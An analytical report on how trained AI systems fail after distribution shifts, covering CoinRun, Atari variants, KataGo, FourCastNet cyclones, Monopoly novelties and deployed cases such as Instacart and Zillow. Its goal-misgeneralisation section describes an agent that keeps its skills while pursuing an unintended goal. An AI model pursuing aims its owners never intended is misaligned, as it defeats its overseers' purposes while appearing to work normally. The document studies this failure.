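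Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models to find tumours in tissue samples and then tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. The new hospital stained and photographed its samples differently. Models that had scored 95% on samples from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and strongly varying the training images only narrowed it.

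*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines a shift in how labels are distributed across data sources. Across five training runs, it finds no strong correlation between a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst before the shift and after it, though five runs are too few to rule one out. The size of the shift predicted accuracy much better, since accuracy fell steadily as conditions moved away from those of training. Developers can measure that decline in advance with a stress test if they know which relation in the data to vary.

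### Errors that compound

An agent's action also affects which situation it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed agents that learn by copying an expert. If a manager orders stock on time, the records don't show what to do when the shelves are empty. An agent that copies those records and orders late once may face a situation the manager never faced.

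Suppose such an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it stays in situations like the expert's. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it makes an average of one mistake in a run of 100 steps and two in a run of 200, so the average grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Suppose it never recovers, so that every step after its first mistake is also wrong. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%, and the average number of wrong steps is about 37. In a run of 200 steps the average is about 114, three times as many for twice the length. Ross and Bagnell's ceiling is T²ε for T steps and an error rate of ε, so it grows with the square of the number of steps. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate it is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so a mistake at every step would still be within the ceiling.

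An agent's own mistakes can shift the distribution of situations it faces, even when nothing outside changes. A regime change makes this worse by raising the chance of a first mistake. How much harm follows depends on whether the agent can recover. An agent that orders too little stock for a shop one week can usually order more the next, but one that drives a car off the road may be unable to get back on it.

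Ross and Bagnell also reduced the problem by training agents over several rounds of interaction. They gradually handed control from the expert's policy to the learned one, so that the agents practised in situations their own actions had led to. This gave stronger guarantees, and better results in a racing game and in Mario Bros. It helps after a regime change only if the new situations resemble the ones the agent practised in.

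### Competent at the wrong task

In the failures described so far, the agent loses competence after a shift. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was the agent's only source of reward and, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent could still get past the monsters and obstacles skilfully to the end of the level, but it missed the coin on the way.

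Training left the aim underspecified because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward in every level. The reward therefore gave the agent no reason to learn one rather than the other, and more skill would only have brought it to the end wall faster. This is a problem for the view that general intelligence is the whole remedy, because a very adaptable agent could find ways to keep pursuing an aim its owner never intended. Such a failure is also harder to notice, since everything except the result looks normal.

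A little variety in training can correct what an agent learns to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and finds that the agent learns to collect it anywhere in the level. The researchers knew which coincidence to break, but developers facing an unforeseen change would not. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. Its agent trained with the coin always at the end, then kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and came to pursue the coin. This is one result in one game, but it suggests that a narrow agent can sometimes adapt after a shift.

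### When accuracy before and after rises together

The bounds from Ben-David and from Ross and Bagnell describe the worst case, and developers can reply that actual shifts are seldom so unfavourable. The best evidence for this reply comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy after a shift. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other, and models that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it.

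The line is clearest when each percentage is converted into standard deviations, as the reorder formula converted 95% into 1.645. In one test, models trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were given images from 2016 to 2018, and Miller and colleagues scored the models on the region where they did worst. Across 162 models, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. For 219 models tested on a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the figure was 99.6%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line rather than off it.

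The relation helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't mean the models stay accurate. Suppose a shift lowers every model by one standard deviation on this scale. A model that was right 99% of the time falls to 91%, one at 95% falls to 74%, and one at 90% falls to 61%. The models keep the same order, but even the best may be too inaccurate to use.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the line mainly after modest shifts. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions on the set of models, their accuracies must lie close to a line, and that this guarantee loosens as the shift grows. It may therefore be loose after a regime change, which may be a much larger shift than a new photograph collection that copies the old one's methods.

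### Where the relation breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions, including the tumour images and some artificial distortions of photographs. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real data on which models with better scores before the shift do worse after it. On such data, a developer who keeps only the model with the best test score before the shift will discard the models that would have done best after it.

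Noisy data can produce the same reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, showed that it can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. The paper also showed that more data does not solve the problem and may make it worse. In one of their tests, on handwritten digits whose colour hinted at the answer, the usual relation returned when they removed the wrong labels or stopped training before the models had memorised them.

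An overall correlation can also hide a reversal in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Over all 71,433 test images, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of +0.86. They then searched for images on which the relation reversed, and found 55,000, about 77%, with a correlation of −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disorders of the lining of the lungs.

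The researchers searched for images that would show a reversal, so we can infer little from the result about a typical group of patients. But they checked the reversal on models they had not used in the search, and randomly chosen images still showed the positive correlation. The extent of the reversal also varied widely, and in a collection of drawings and photographs, they found a clear reversal on only 250 of 3,929 images.

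*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that under those conditions accuracy before the shift is no longer correlated with accuracy after it. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a shift as one that reverses or sufficiently weakens non-causal correlations. Most of the leading benchmarks contain no such shift, so good results on them are poor evidence of how a model will perform when a shortcut fails. The later paper recommends collecting data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

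Developers can get some warning without knowing the correct answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models agree before and after a shift. When models' accuracy after the shift rises in a line with their accuracy before it, agreement follows nearly the same line. When the relation is weak for accuracy, it is also weak for agreement. This check works less well when models rely on shortcuts, because models that share a shortcut can agree on wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that both relations then bend into a crescent, with agreement lying above accuracy.

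Good performance under one kind of shift may also be weak evidence of good performance under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2026) compares the results of three families of language models on several shifted test sets, controlling for performance on familiar data. The results correlate positively for some pairs of test sets and negatively for others, depending on the model. A stock agent that has coped with a simulated dock strike may therefore be no better prepared for a change in what customers buy.

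## Experiments that change the conditions for specialised systems

The theorems limit what training can guarantee, but only experiments can establish how much a working system loses when its conditions change. Researchers usually train a system, change one thing and test it again without further training. Because they choose the changes, often to find failures, their results are better evidence of how badly a fixed policy can fail than of how often it will.

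### Easier games, lower scores

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) trained A3C, one of the best neural-network agents of the time, on the standard game and then moved the paddle up a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points per game. Their own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another and used them to plan, averaged 41. With an extra wall in the middle of the screen, A3C averaged 10 and their system averaged 35.

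This early comparison has gaps. The paper gives no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers cannot calculate how far its score fell. The games also had no randomness, and the planning system received the exact position of every object. Giving A3C the same information, though, raised its score with the moved paddle only to 11.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and co-workers, 2025) reports a much larger test on 17 Atari 2600 games. The researchers used agents from six learning algorithms, all trained only on the original games for 200 million frames each, or nearly 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. They then changed values in the games' memory to produce 32 variants. Most of these should be easier than the original, or differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as colour. Each agent played 30 episodes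 of each game and variant, and its score was the average of the middle half of its results.

An agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, lost more than half its score on 18 of the 32 variants, lost less than half on eight, and improved on six. The table compares the agent with people who played the same variants.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | People, original | People, altered |
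|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, weaker opponent | 18 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 18 | 36 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in easier positions | 301 | 9 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 | 0 | 269 | 242 |

In Freeway, the player must cross a busy road. Five of the six agents did far worse once the cars stood still, and three of them scored zero. The sixth, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, went from 33 to 35. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the ball moves by the same rules whoever the opponent is. An agent that begins to miss the ball when the opponent moves differently has probably been using the opponent's movements to predict where the ball will go. That would be a shortcut of the kind described earlier, and it would not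 have lowered the agent's score in the original game.

Some scores may have fallen for other reasons, because an alteration can change how many points are available. In one variant of Asterix, an agent that presses buttons at random scores nearly ten times as much as in the original. People also scored less on the altered Ms. Pac-Man. But this does not explain the results in Freeway or Kangaroo, where people's scores rose while the agent's collapsed.

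For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 160 people online and assigned each of them one game. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then the variant for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variant in 13 of 15 games. Each game had only about 11 players, and because everyone played the original first, part of the improvement may come from practice.

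People also had much less skill to lose. They averaged −15 in ordinary Pong, where PPO scored 18. Against the weaker opponent the two were nearly level, with people at −12 and PPO at −15. The comparison shows that people lost little of their ability when the games changed, but it doesn't show that they are better at the altered games in general.

Unlike the agents, the people were learning while they played. The experiment is therefore good evidence for premise 2, which concerns fixed policies, but weak evidence that general intelligence made the difference. A narrow learner given another 15 minutes of training on each variant would have been a fairer comparison, although 15 minutes is very little next to 39 days.

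Delfosse and Blüml's team also trained PPO agents on inputs that pick out the objects on the screen, to test whether a better description of the screen would help. Painting the player's boxer red cut the ordinary agent's score from 99 points to −1, while an agent that saw only the outlines of objects scored 96 both before and after. But the new inputs did not prevent failures when a game's behaviour changed. With the dangers removed from Kangaroo, every one of these agents scored zero, including one that had scored 8,425 on the original. Against the weaker Pong opponent, the score of an agent whose input was a list of object properties fell from 19 to −20. The new inputs removed the reliance on colour, but the agents could still rely on the wrong objects.

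The study is a preprint presented at workshops in 2025. *JAXtari* (2026) cites the study's main finding as a reason to rebuild Atari-style games in a form researchers can edit directly. These editable games should make it easier to check the result on other agents.

### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their most successful method, the cyclic attack, draws KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is and doesn't defend it in time to stop the attacker from capturing the whole group.

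The attack could still win when KataGo searched more, examining up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, also learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness is not confined to one copy of KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested how well this worked. They trained the old attacker further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers also added positions from the new attack. The researchers then trained another attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions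 per move. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones.

The new attackers won less often than the original one had against an undefended KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues suggest the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But each round of training covered only the attacks already known, and the researchers could still find a variation it did not cover.

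These results are hard to apply directly to wars and pandemics, because an opponent that searches for weaknesses is a harder test than a change in the world. Suppose an agent plays badly in one situation out of 100,000. An event that puts it into one new situation at random has a one-in-100,000 chance of exposing that weakness. An opponent that can try 500,000 situations has a better than 99% chance of finding it, and can then exploit it in every later game. KataGo might cope well with the great majority of unfamiliar positions and still lose most of its games to these attackers.

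The attackers also had the advantage of practising against a version of KataGo that stayed the same throughout. A human player would be harder to search for weaknesses this way, because they would start to look out for a trick after losing to it several times. Legal and commercial opponents of a deployed system may have an advantage similar to the attackers'. For example, a fraudster can send a bank's fixed detector one small payment after another until a pattern gets through.

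The cyclic attack is a real example of a regime change in the form of a new tactic. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, but this did not help it judge positions that had rarely come up in ordinary play.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. Several now outperform, on many measures, the best conventional models, which calculate the weather from physical equations. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked what an AI model does with a storm stronger than any it has learned from. They call such an event a gray swan, meaning it is physically possible but absent from the record.

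They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the input for the next six hours. The training data covered 1979 to 2015. From these the researchers made several versions:

- The full version contained everything.
- The "no strong cyclones" version left out every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this threshold roughly excludes Category 3 to 5 cyclones.
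- The control version was equally small, but the researchers removed samples at random and kept all the strong cyclones.
- Two more versions left out the strong cyclones of a single ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each storm had 51 slightly different starting conditions, so testing a version on all the storms produced 5,100 forecasts.

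Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, is a clear example. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached the pressure of a Category 5 storm, below 970 hectopascals, although about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover. Their forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm.

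The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the researchers started the forecasts after a cyclone had passed the threshold, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken towards strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The control version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure.

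These errors are dangerous because the networks predicted a serious storm where a devastating one was coming, and nothing in the forecasts showed that they were unreliable. Comparing the versions by average accuracy would not have exposed the problem either, because these networks were about as accurate as the ones trained on everything at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

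Some knowledge did carry over between oceans. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms tested, they did about as well as the full version. Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without any strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

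The networks benefited from training on storms elsewhere that worked in the same way, but not from storms that merely had equally low pressure. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included plenty of equally deep lows from outside the tropics. Those lows draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas a tropical cyclone is driven by heat from condensing water and has its strongest winds circling close to its centre.

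The experiment covers one model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needs relatively little computation to train, though each network still took about a week on four specialised processors. They expect other models that learn in a similar way to have the same problem but have not shown it. The laws of physics stayed the same, so the experiment tested inputs beyond the training range (a covariate shift) rather than a change in how the atmosphere behaves. A network that does poorly on such inputs is unlikely to do better if the laws change as well.

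Models trained on the full record have had mixed results. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassesses Pangu-Weather, another neural network, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than conventional models overall, but did worse on rare paths with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports more favourable results from testing three more recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading conventional system, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

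That result is compatible with the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The historical record contains many severe cyclones, so a model trained on all of it can forecast them well. The researchers had to remove such storms from the record to find out what happens when one is without precedent.

### Undisclosed changes to Monopoly

In the experiments so far, the systems had no means of noticing a change and responding to it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the SAIL-ON programme to develop agents that can do both. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's aim as developing AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in novel situations, as military use would require. Teams tested their agents in several environments, including Monopoly and Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds.

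*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the eight things a novelty could affect: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, both to detect and to accommodate.

The test would have been unfair if teams had known the changes in advance and prepared their agents for them. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains that the Monopoly evaluators kept the program that generated the novelties secret and drew on a library of about 45 to 50 changes. They occasionally released a few used ones so that teams could learn from them. The novelties fell into three categories, which were roughly a new kind of thing in the game (class), a changed property of an existing thing (attribute) and a change in how the game presents things (representation).

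*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an evaluation of one team's agent. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three opponents that followed fixed strategies. The evaluators introduced a novelty in one of the games and kept it for the rest. They scored how reliably the agent reported that something had changed (detection) and how often it won (reaction).

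| Novelty | Detection (%) | Best rival's detection (%) | Games won (%) | Best rival's games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 47 | 20 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 80 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
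| Representation, easy | 52 | 3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32 | 13 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent won more games than the best rival team's agent under eight of the nine novelties, but it was also the better Monopoly player before anything changed. Its lead was 12.9 percentage points without a novelty and averaged 12.1 points with one. The "best rival" may be a different team in each row, which would make the rivals look stronger than any single one was. Even so, most of the agent's advantage after a change seems to come from ordinary skill rather than from its way of adapting.

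The fixed opponents are the better baseline for the value of adaptation. When nothing had changed, the agent won 76.5% of the games, which left the three opponents less than 8% each on average. Under the hard class novelties it won 28.9%, which left them up to 24% each on average. Four equal players would win 25% each, so an agent built to detect and accommodate change had lost nearly all its advantage over opponents that made no attempt to adapt.

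This early result, from 2021, covers only one agent, which is not enough to judge how well the whole approach works. In the table, the agent's score changed by very different amounts depending on the group of novelties. It lost 48 points under one group and gained 18 under another, apparently because the changed property suited its strategy.

The table also has no results for the same agent with its adaptation switched off, so we cannot tell, for example, how much of the remaining 70.5% under the easy attribute novelties the agent would have won without adapting.

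### What determines the size of the loss

People can't reliably judge how much a change will hurt an agent's performance by how different the conditions look to them. In Delfosse and Blüml's team's experiments with Breakout, the effect depended on whether the agent's policy relied on what changed. Painting all the bricks red changed a large part of the screen, and PPO's score went from 391 to 413. When the team painted the paddle and ball red, which changed only a few pixels, PPO scored 4.

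The same change can therefore help one agent and harm another. When the researchers made the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner stand still, the score of an agent trained with IMPALA rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, while that of an agent trained with PPO on the same game fell from about 29,000 to 4,000. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) account for this in their tests of language-model agents by changing only conditions that a successful attempt had relied on.

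Before deployment, designers can list what a policy relies on and test what happens when each item fails. Listing these things is easier than listing everything that might happen in the world. But a neural network's reliance on something may become apparent only when that thing changes. Few people would have guessed, for example, that an agent expert at Freeway relied on the cars moving.

An agent cannot respond to a change it has no way of observing, but observing the change may not help. When the cyclone forecasts started from a storm already beyond the training range, the input included the unprecedented pressure, and the networks still predicted a return to familiar values. In the Monopoly results, detecting novelties was almost unrelated to winning, with a correlation of about 0.17 across the nine groups of novelties. The agent detected only a third of the harder representation novelties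 but won as often as ever, evidently because they did not affect its strategy. It detected nearly half of the hard class novelties and lost most of its games.

To cope with a change, an agent has to notice it, work out what it affects and have a better action available. Detection alone is still useful if a person can take over, but FourCastNet's confident errors would have prevented that.

Performance falls less when the agent has learned a structure that the change doesn't affect. Kansky and colleagues' planning system coped with the moved paddle because it had learned how balls bounce, which hadn't changed, rather than which movements had brought points. FourCastNet partly succeeded in an unfamiliar ocean for a similar reason, as cyclones form in much the same way in both basins.

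It is tempting to conclude that developers should build the known physics into the network. Sun and colleagues tested one part of this idea. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the surface, the force from the difference in pressure approximately balances the effects of the wind's circular path and the Earth's rotation:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from the centre, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The networks trained on everything violated it about as much as those trained without strong cyclones, yet they forecast the strong storms fairly well. Enforcing the balance might therefore do little to improve forecasts of unprecedented storms, and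 examples of similar storms seem to have mattered more.

Weather models based on physical equations do not depend on past examples in the same way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a comparison from the same year by Zhang and colleagues, in which physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes. These physics-based models are as narrow as FourCastNet, since they only simulate the atmosphere, but they can forecast a record storm without general intelligence because their equations apply to storms of any strength. Nobody has equations for customers or governments that are as reliable as those for air, and Lucas's critique gives reason to expect many estimated relations between them to fail just when policy changes.

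## Deployed systems in pandemics, wars and market breaks

In the experiments, researchers changed one thing and held everything else constant. Field evidence covers changes that really happen, but it is harder to tell how much of a failure comes from the system's training, because many things change at once and there is rarely a similar, unaffected system for comparison.

Such evidence also exaggerates how often systems fail, because a robotaxi stuck in an intersection makes the news while the many that drive through without trouble go unreported. But private firms have little reason to publish their errors, so if a tariff causes errors in an importer's ordering software, outsiders may never find out. The best-documented cases come from companies that had to answer to investors, regulators or the press, and from hospitals and electricity markets that researchers could study.

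Premise 2 concerns fixed policies, but in most of these cases people soon retrained the system, overrode it or switched it off. The results therefore depend on their decisions as well as on the original policy.

### Empty shelves at Instacart

Instacart delivers groceries in North America. Customers order through its app, and its shoppers collect the goods from ordinary stores. Instacart doesn't control the stores' stock, so it uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given item in a given store. The model learns from the items that shoppers mark as found or not found.

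In March 2020, Instacart customers who had bought toilet paper only occasionally began to stockpile it, along with wipes, hand gel, eggs and cheese. Order volume rose to 500% above the previous year's, according to Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. Vanian (2020) interviewed the company's machine learning director for *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* and reported that a metric of the model's accuracy had fallen from 93% to 61%. Engineers noticed the fall and retrained the model, and by 9 June the metric had recovered to about 85%.

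In the most instructive repair, the engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks of shoppers' reports to at most ten days. Suppose the old period was four weeks and buying habits had changed ten days ago. Then 18 of the 28 days, or 64% of the data, would predate the change, whereas a ten-day period would include none of those days. But with 10 days of data instead of 28, random error in an average is about 1.7 times as large, which is why a company would not want so short a period in normal times. The engineers also updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours and adjusted the model's settings.

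Instacart later explained that its models react slowly to abrupt changes because they need many new observations first, so the company developed adjustable thresholds for how likely an item must be to be in stock before the app offers it. The model still estimates that probability, but staff can change the threshold for a single retailer, place or category without retraining the model. If they raise it, customers see fewer products and shoppers find more of what customers order. Instacart still recorded spikes in cancelled orders during smaller crises, such as floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

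Another measure made stock levels easier to predict. VentureBeat reports that Instacart built a tool that let retailers limit how many of each item a customer could buy, and used it to track limits in more than 25,000 stores. If no customer can empty a shelf alone, the model's estimate is likely to stay valid for longer.

Instacart's model regained most of the accuracy it lost in the pandemic while remaining narrow. But engineers, rather than the model, identified that month-old data had become misleading. The case therefore supports premise 2 and leaves open whether a narrow learner could have adapted without them.

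### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

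Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients, and the model generated 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after the first case, they had 6,634 patients, but the model generated 1,363 alerts a day, an increase of 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% over that period, and reached 23% two weeks later.

Some of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and sent the healthier patients, who were less likely to set off alerts, elsewhere or home. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, and the rest had kept doing so at the old rate, there would have been 953 alerts a day, as before, from 14% of the remaining patients. The rise from 14% to 21% must have another cause, most likely that the patients were different and sicker.

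Nurses at the University of Michigan were the first to notice the problem, reporting too many alerts from the model. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, without needing to work out what was wrong with the model.

The study shows that the model's behaviour changed, but Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even correct alerts could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease. It is also unclear whether turning the alerts off harmed patients, because sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes before the pandemic.

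### Electricity prices and the war in Ukraine

In Europe's day-ahead electricity market, companies bid before noon for power delivered the next day. They use price forecasts to decide what to bid, when to run a power station and when to charge a battery. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and German electricity prices peaked around August that year, after gas had become scarce and expensive.

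Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, tested when forecasts became less accurate. They estimated a model on early data and did not refit it, which makes their study an unusually direct test of a fixed policy. They did this because, when researchers keep refitting a model, its record of normal errors soon includes those from the crisis, and a test that compares new errors with old ones may then find no break.

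Kreye and Sibbertsen found that forecast accuracy broke down in all five European markets they examined. The estimated dates were 28 July 2021 for the Netherlands, 22 September for Denmark and Germany, 5 October for France and 26 November for Norway, all three to seven months before the invasion of Ukraine. They attribute the 2021 price rise to a recovery in demand after the pandemic that supply could not match, and give tighter European limits on carbon emissions as a possible further cause.

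The war therefore doesn't explain the whole failure. It may have done further damage that the test missed, because the test looks for only one break in each market. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) studies the prices themselves in ten European markets and finds breaks that coincide with events of 2022, including cuts in Russian supplies and European policy measures.

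Kreye and Sibbertsen found no significant loss of accuracy for the same fixed forecasting model at two of five American trading hubs, Mid-C and Palo Verde. The model lost accuracy where the energy crisis hit hard, and the crisis was milder at these two hubs, which makes them the nearest thing to a control group in any of these cases.

Most working forecasters refit their models, so El Mahtout and Ziel (2026) provide a more realistic test in *Electricity Price Forecasting*. They forecast German market prices with several models, refitting each one daily on the data available at the time. The table gives the average size of the error in euros per megawatt-hour.

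| Model | January–August 2021 | September 2021–January 2023 | January 2023–January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten combined networks | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 |
| Deep neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| Linear model (LEAR) | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |
| Additive model with online learning | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 |

Errors were 4.1 to 4.6 times as large during the crisis as before it, even though every model was learning daily. A year after the worst of the crisis, errors were still about twice as large as before it, or more.

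These figures overstate the failure, because a 10% error is four times as large in euros when the price is four times as high. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) notes that prices and the errors of a naive forecasting rule were both significantly higher in 2022. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) finds that electricity markets were on average more predictable before the crisis. Any forecaster, however intelligent, would probably have lost some accuracy during it.

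The combined networks did best throughout, and during the crisis their error was 18% below that of the deep neural network. Each day the method gave more weight to the networks that had recently forecast well. The models also received the latest prices of gas, coal, oil and carbon permits. When Russian gas stopped flowing, their inputs included a very high gas price, though no information about the war. A fuel price can help in the same way as an input for the closed sea route, and in the 2025 study of recurrent networks, forecasts got worse without fuel prices.

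Faster learning did not always help. El Mahtout and Ziel varied how many recent days of data one of their networks used for each daily update. Its average error was 27 euros with a single day and 12.39 euros with the number they had selected. They ran this comparison on the calmer period from 2023 to early 2025, but Instacart's engineers faced the same tradeoff between using recent data and having enough of it.

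All these electricity results come from back-tests, in which researchers run a method on past data as if the later data were unknown. Although the forecasts used only earlier prices, the researchers designed their methods knowing that a crisis had occurred. A company that relied on such a model in 2021 would not have had that knowledge.

### Zillow's houses

The American property website Zillow ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought, renovated and resold houses. To profit, it had to predict what a house would sell for months later. Investors who sued the company alleged that it originally used an algorithm together with the judgment of pricing analysts to set its offers, according to a court order in the case, *Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024).

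On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in three months and sold only 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each of the houses bought in that period, or 8% of Zillow's average selling price of $387,000.

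Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". On this account, Zillow Offers is a standard example of a model that failed when the market changed.

The investors, however, allege that the algorithm lagged behind rising prices in the first half of 2021, so that Zillow offered too little and missed its purchase targets (Law Street Media, *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*). The complaint published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026) alleges that managers then overrode the model through Project Ketchup, a programme meant to catch up with competitors, by adding "overlays" to the algorithm's prices in order to buy more houses. A case summary, Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, puts the alleged increase at 4 to 8 percentage points.

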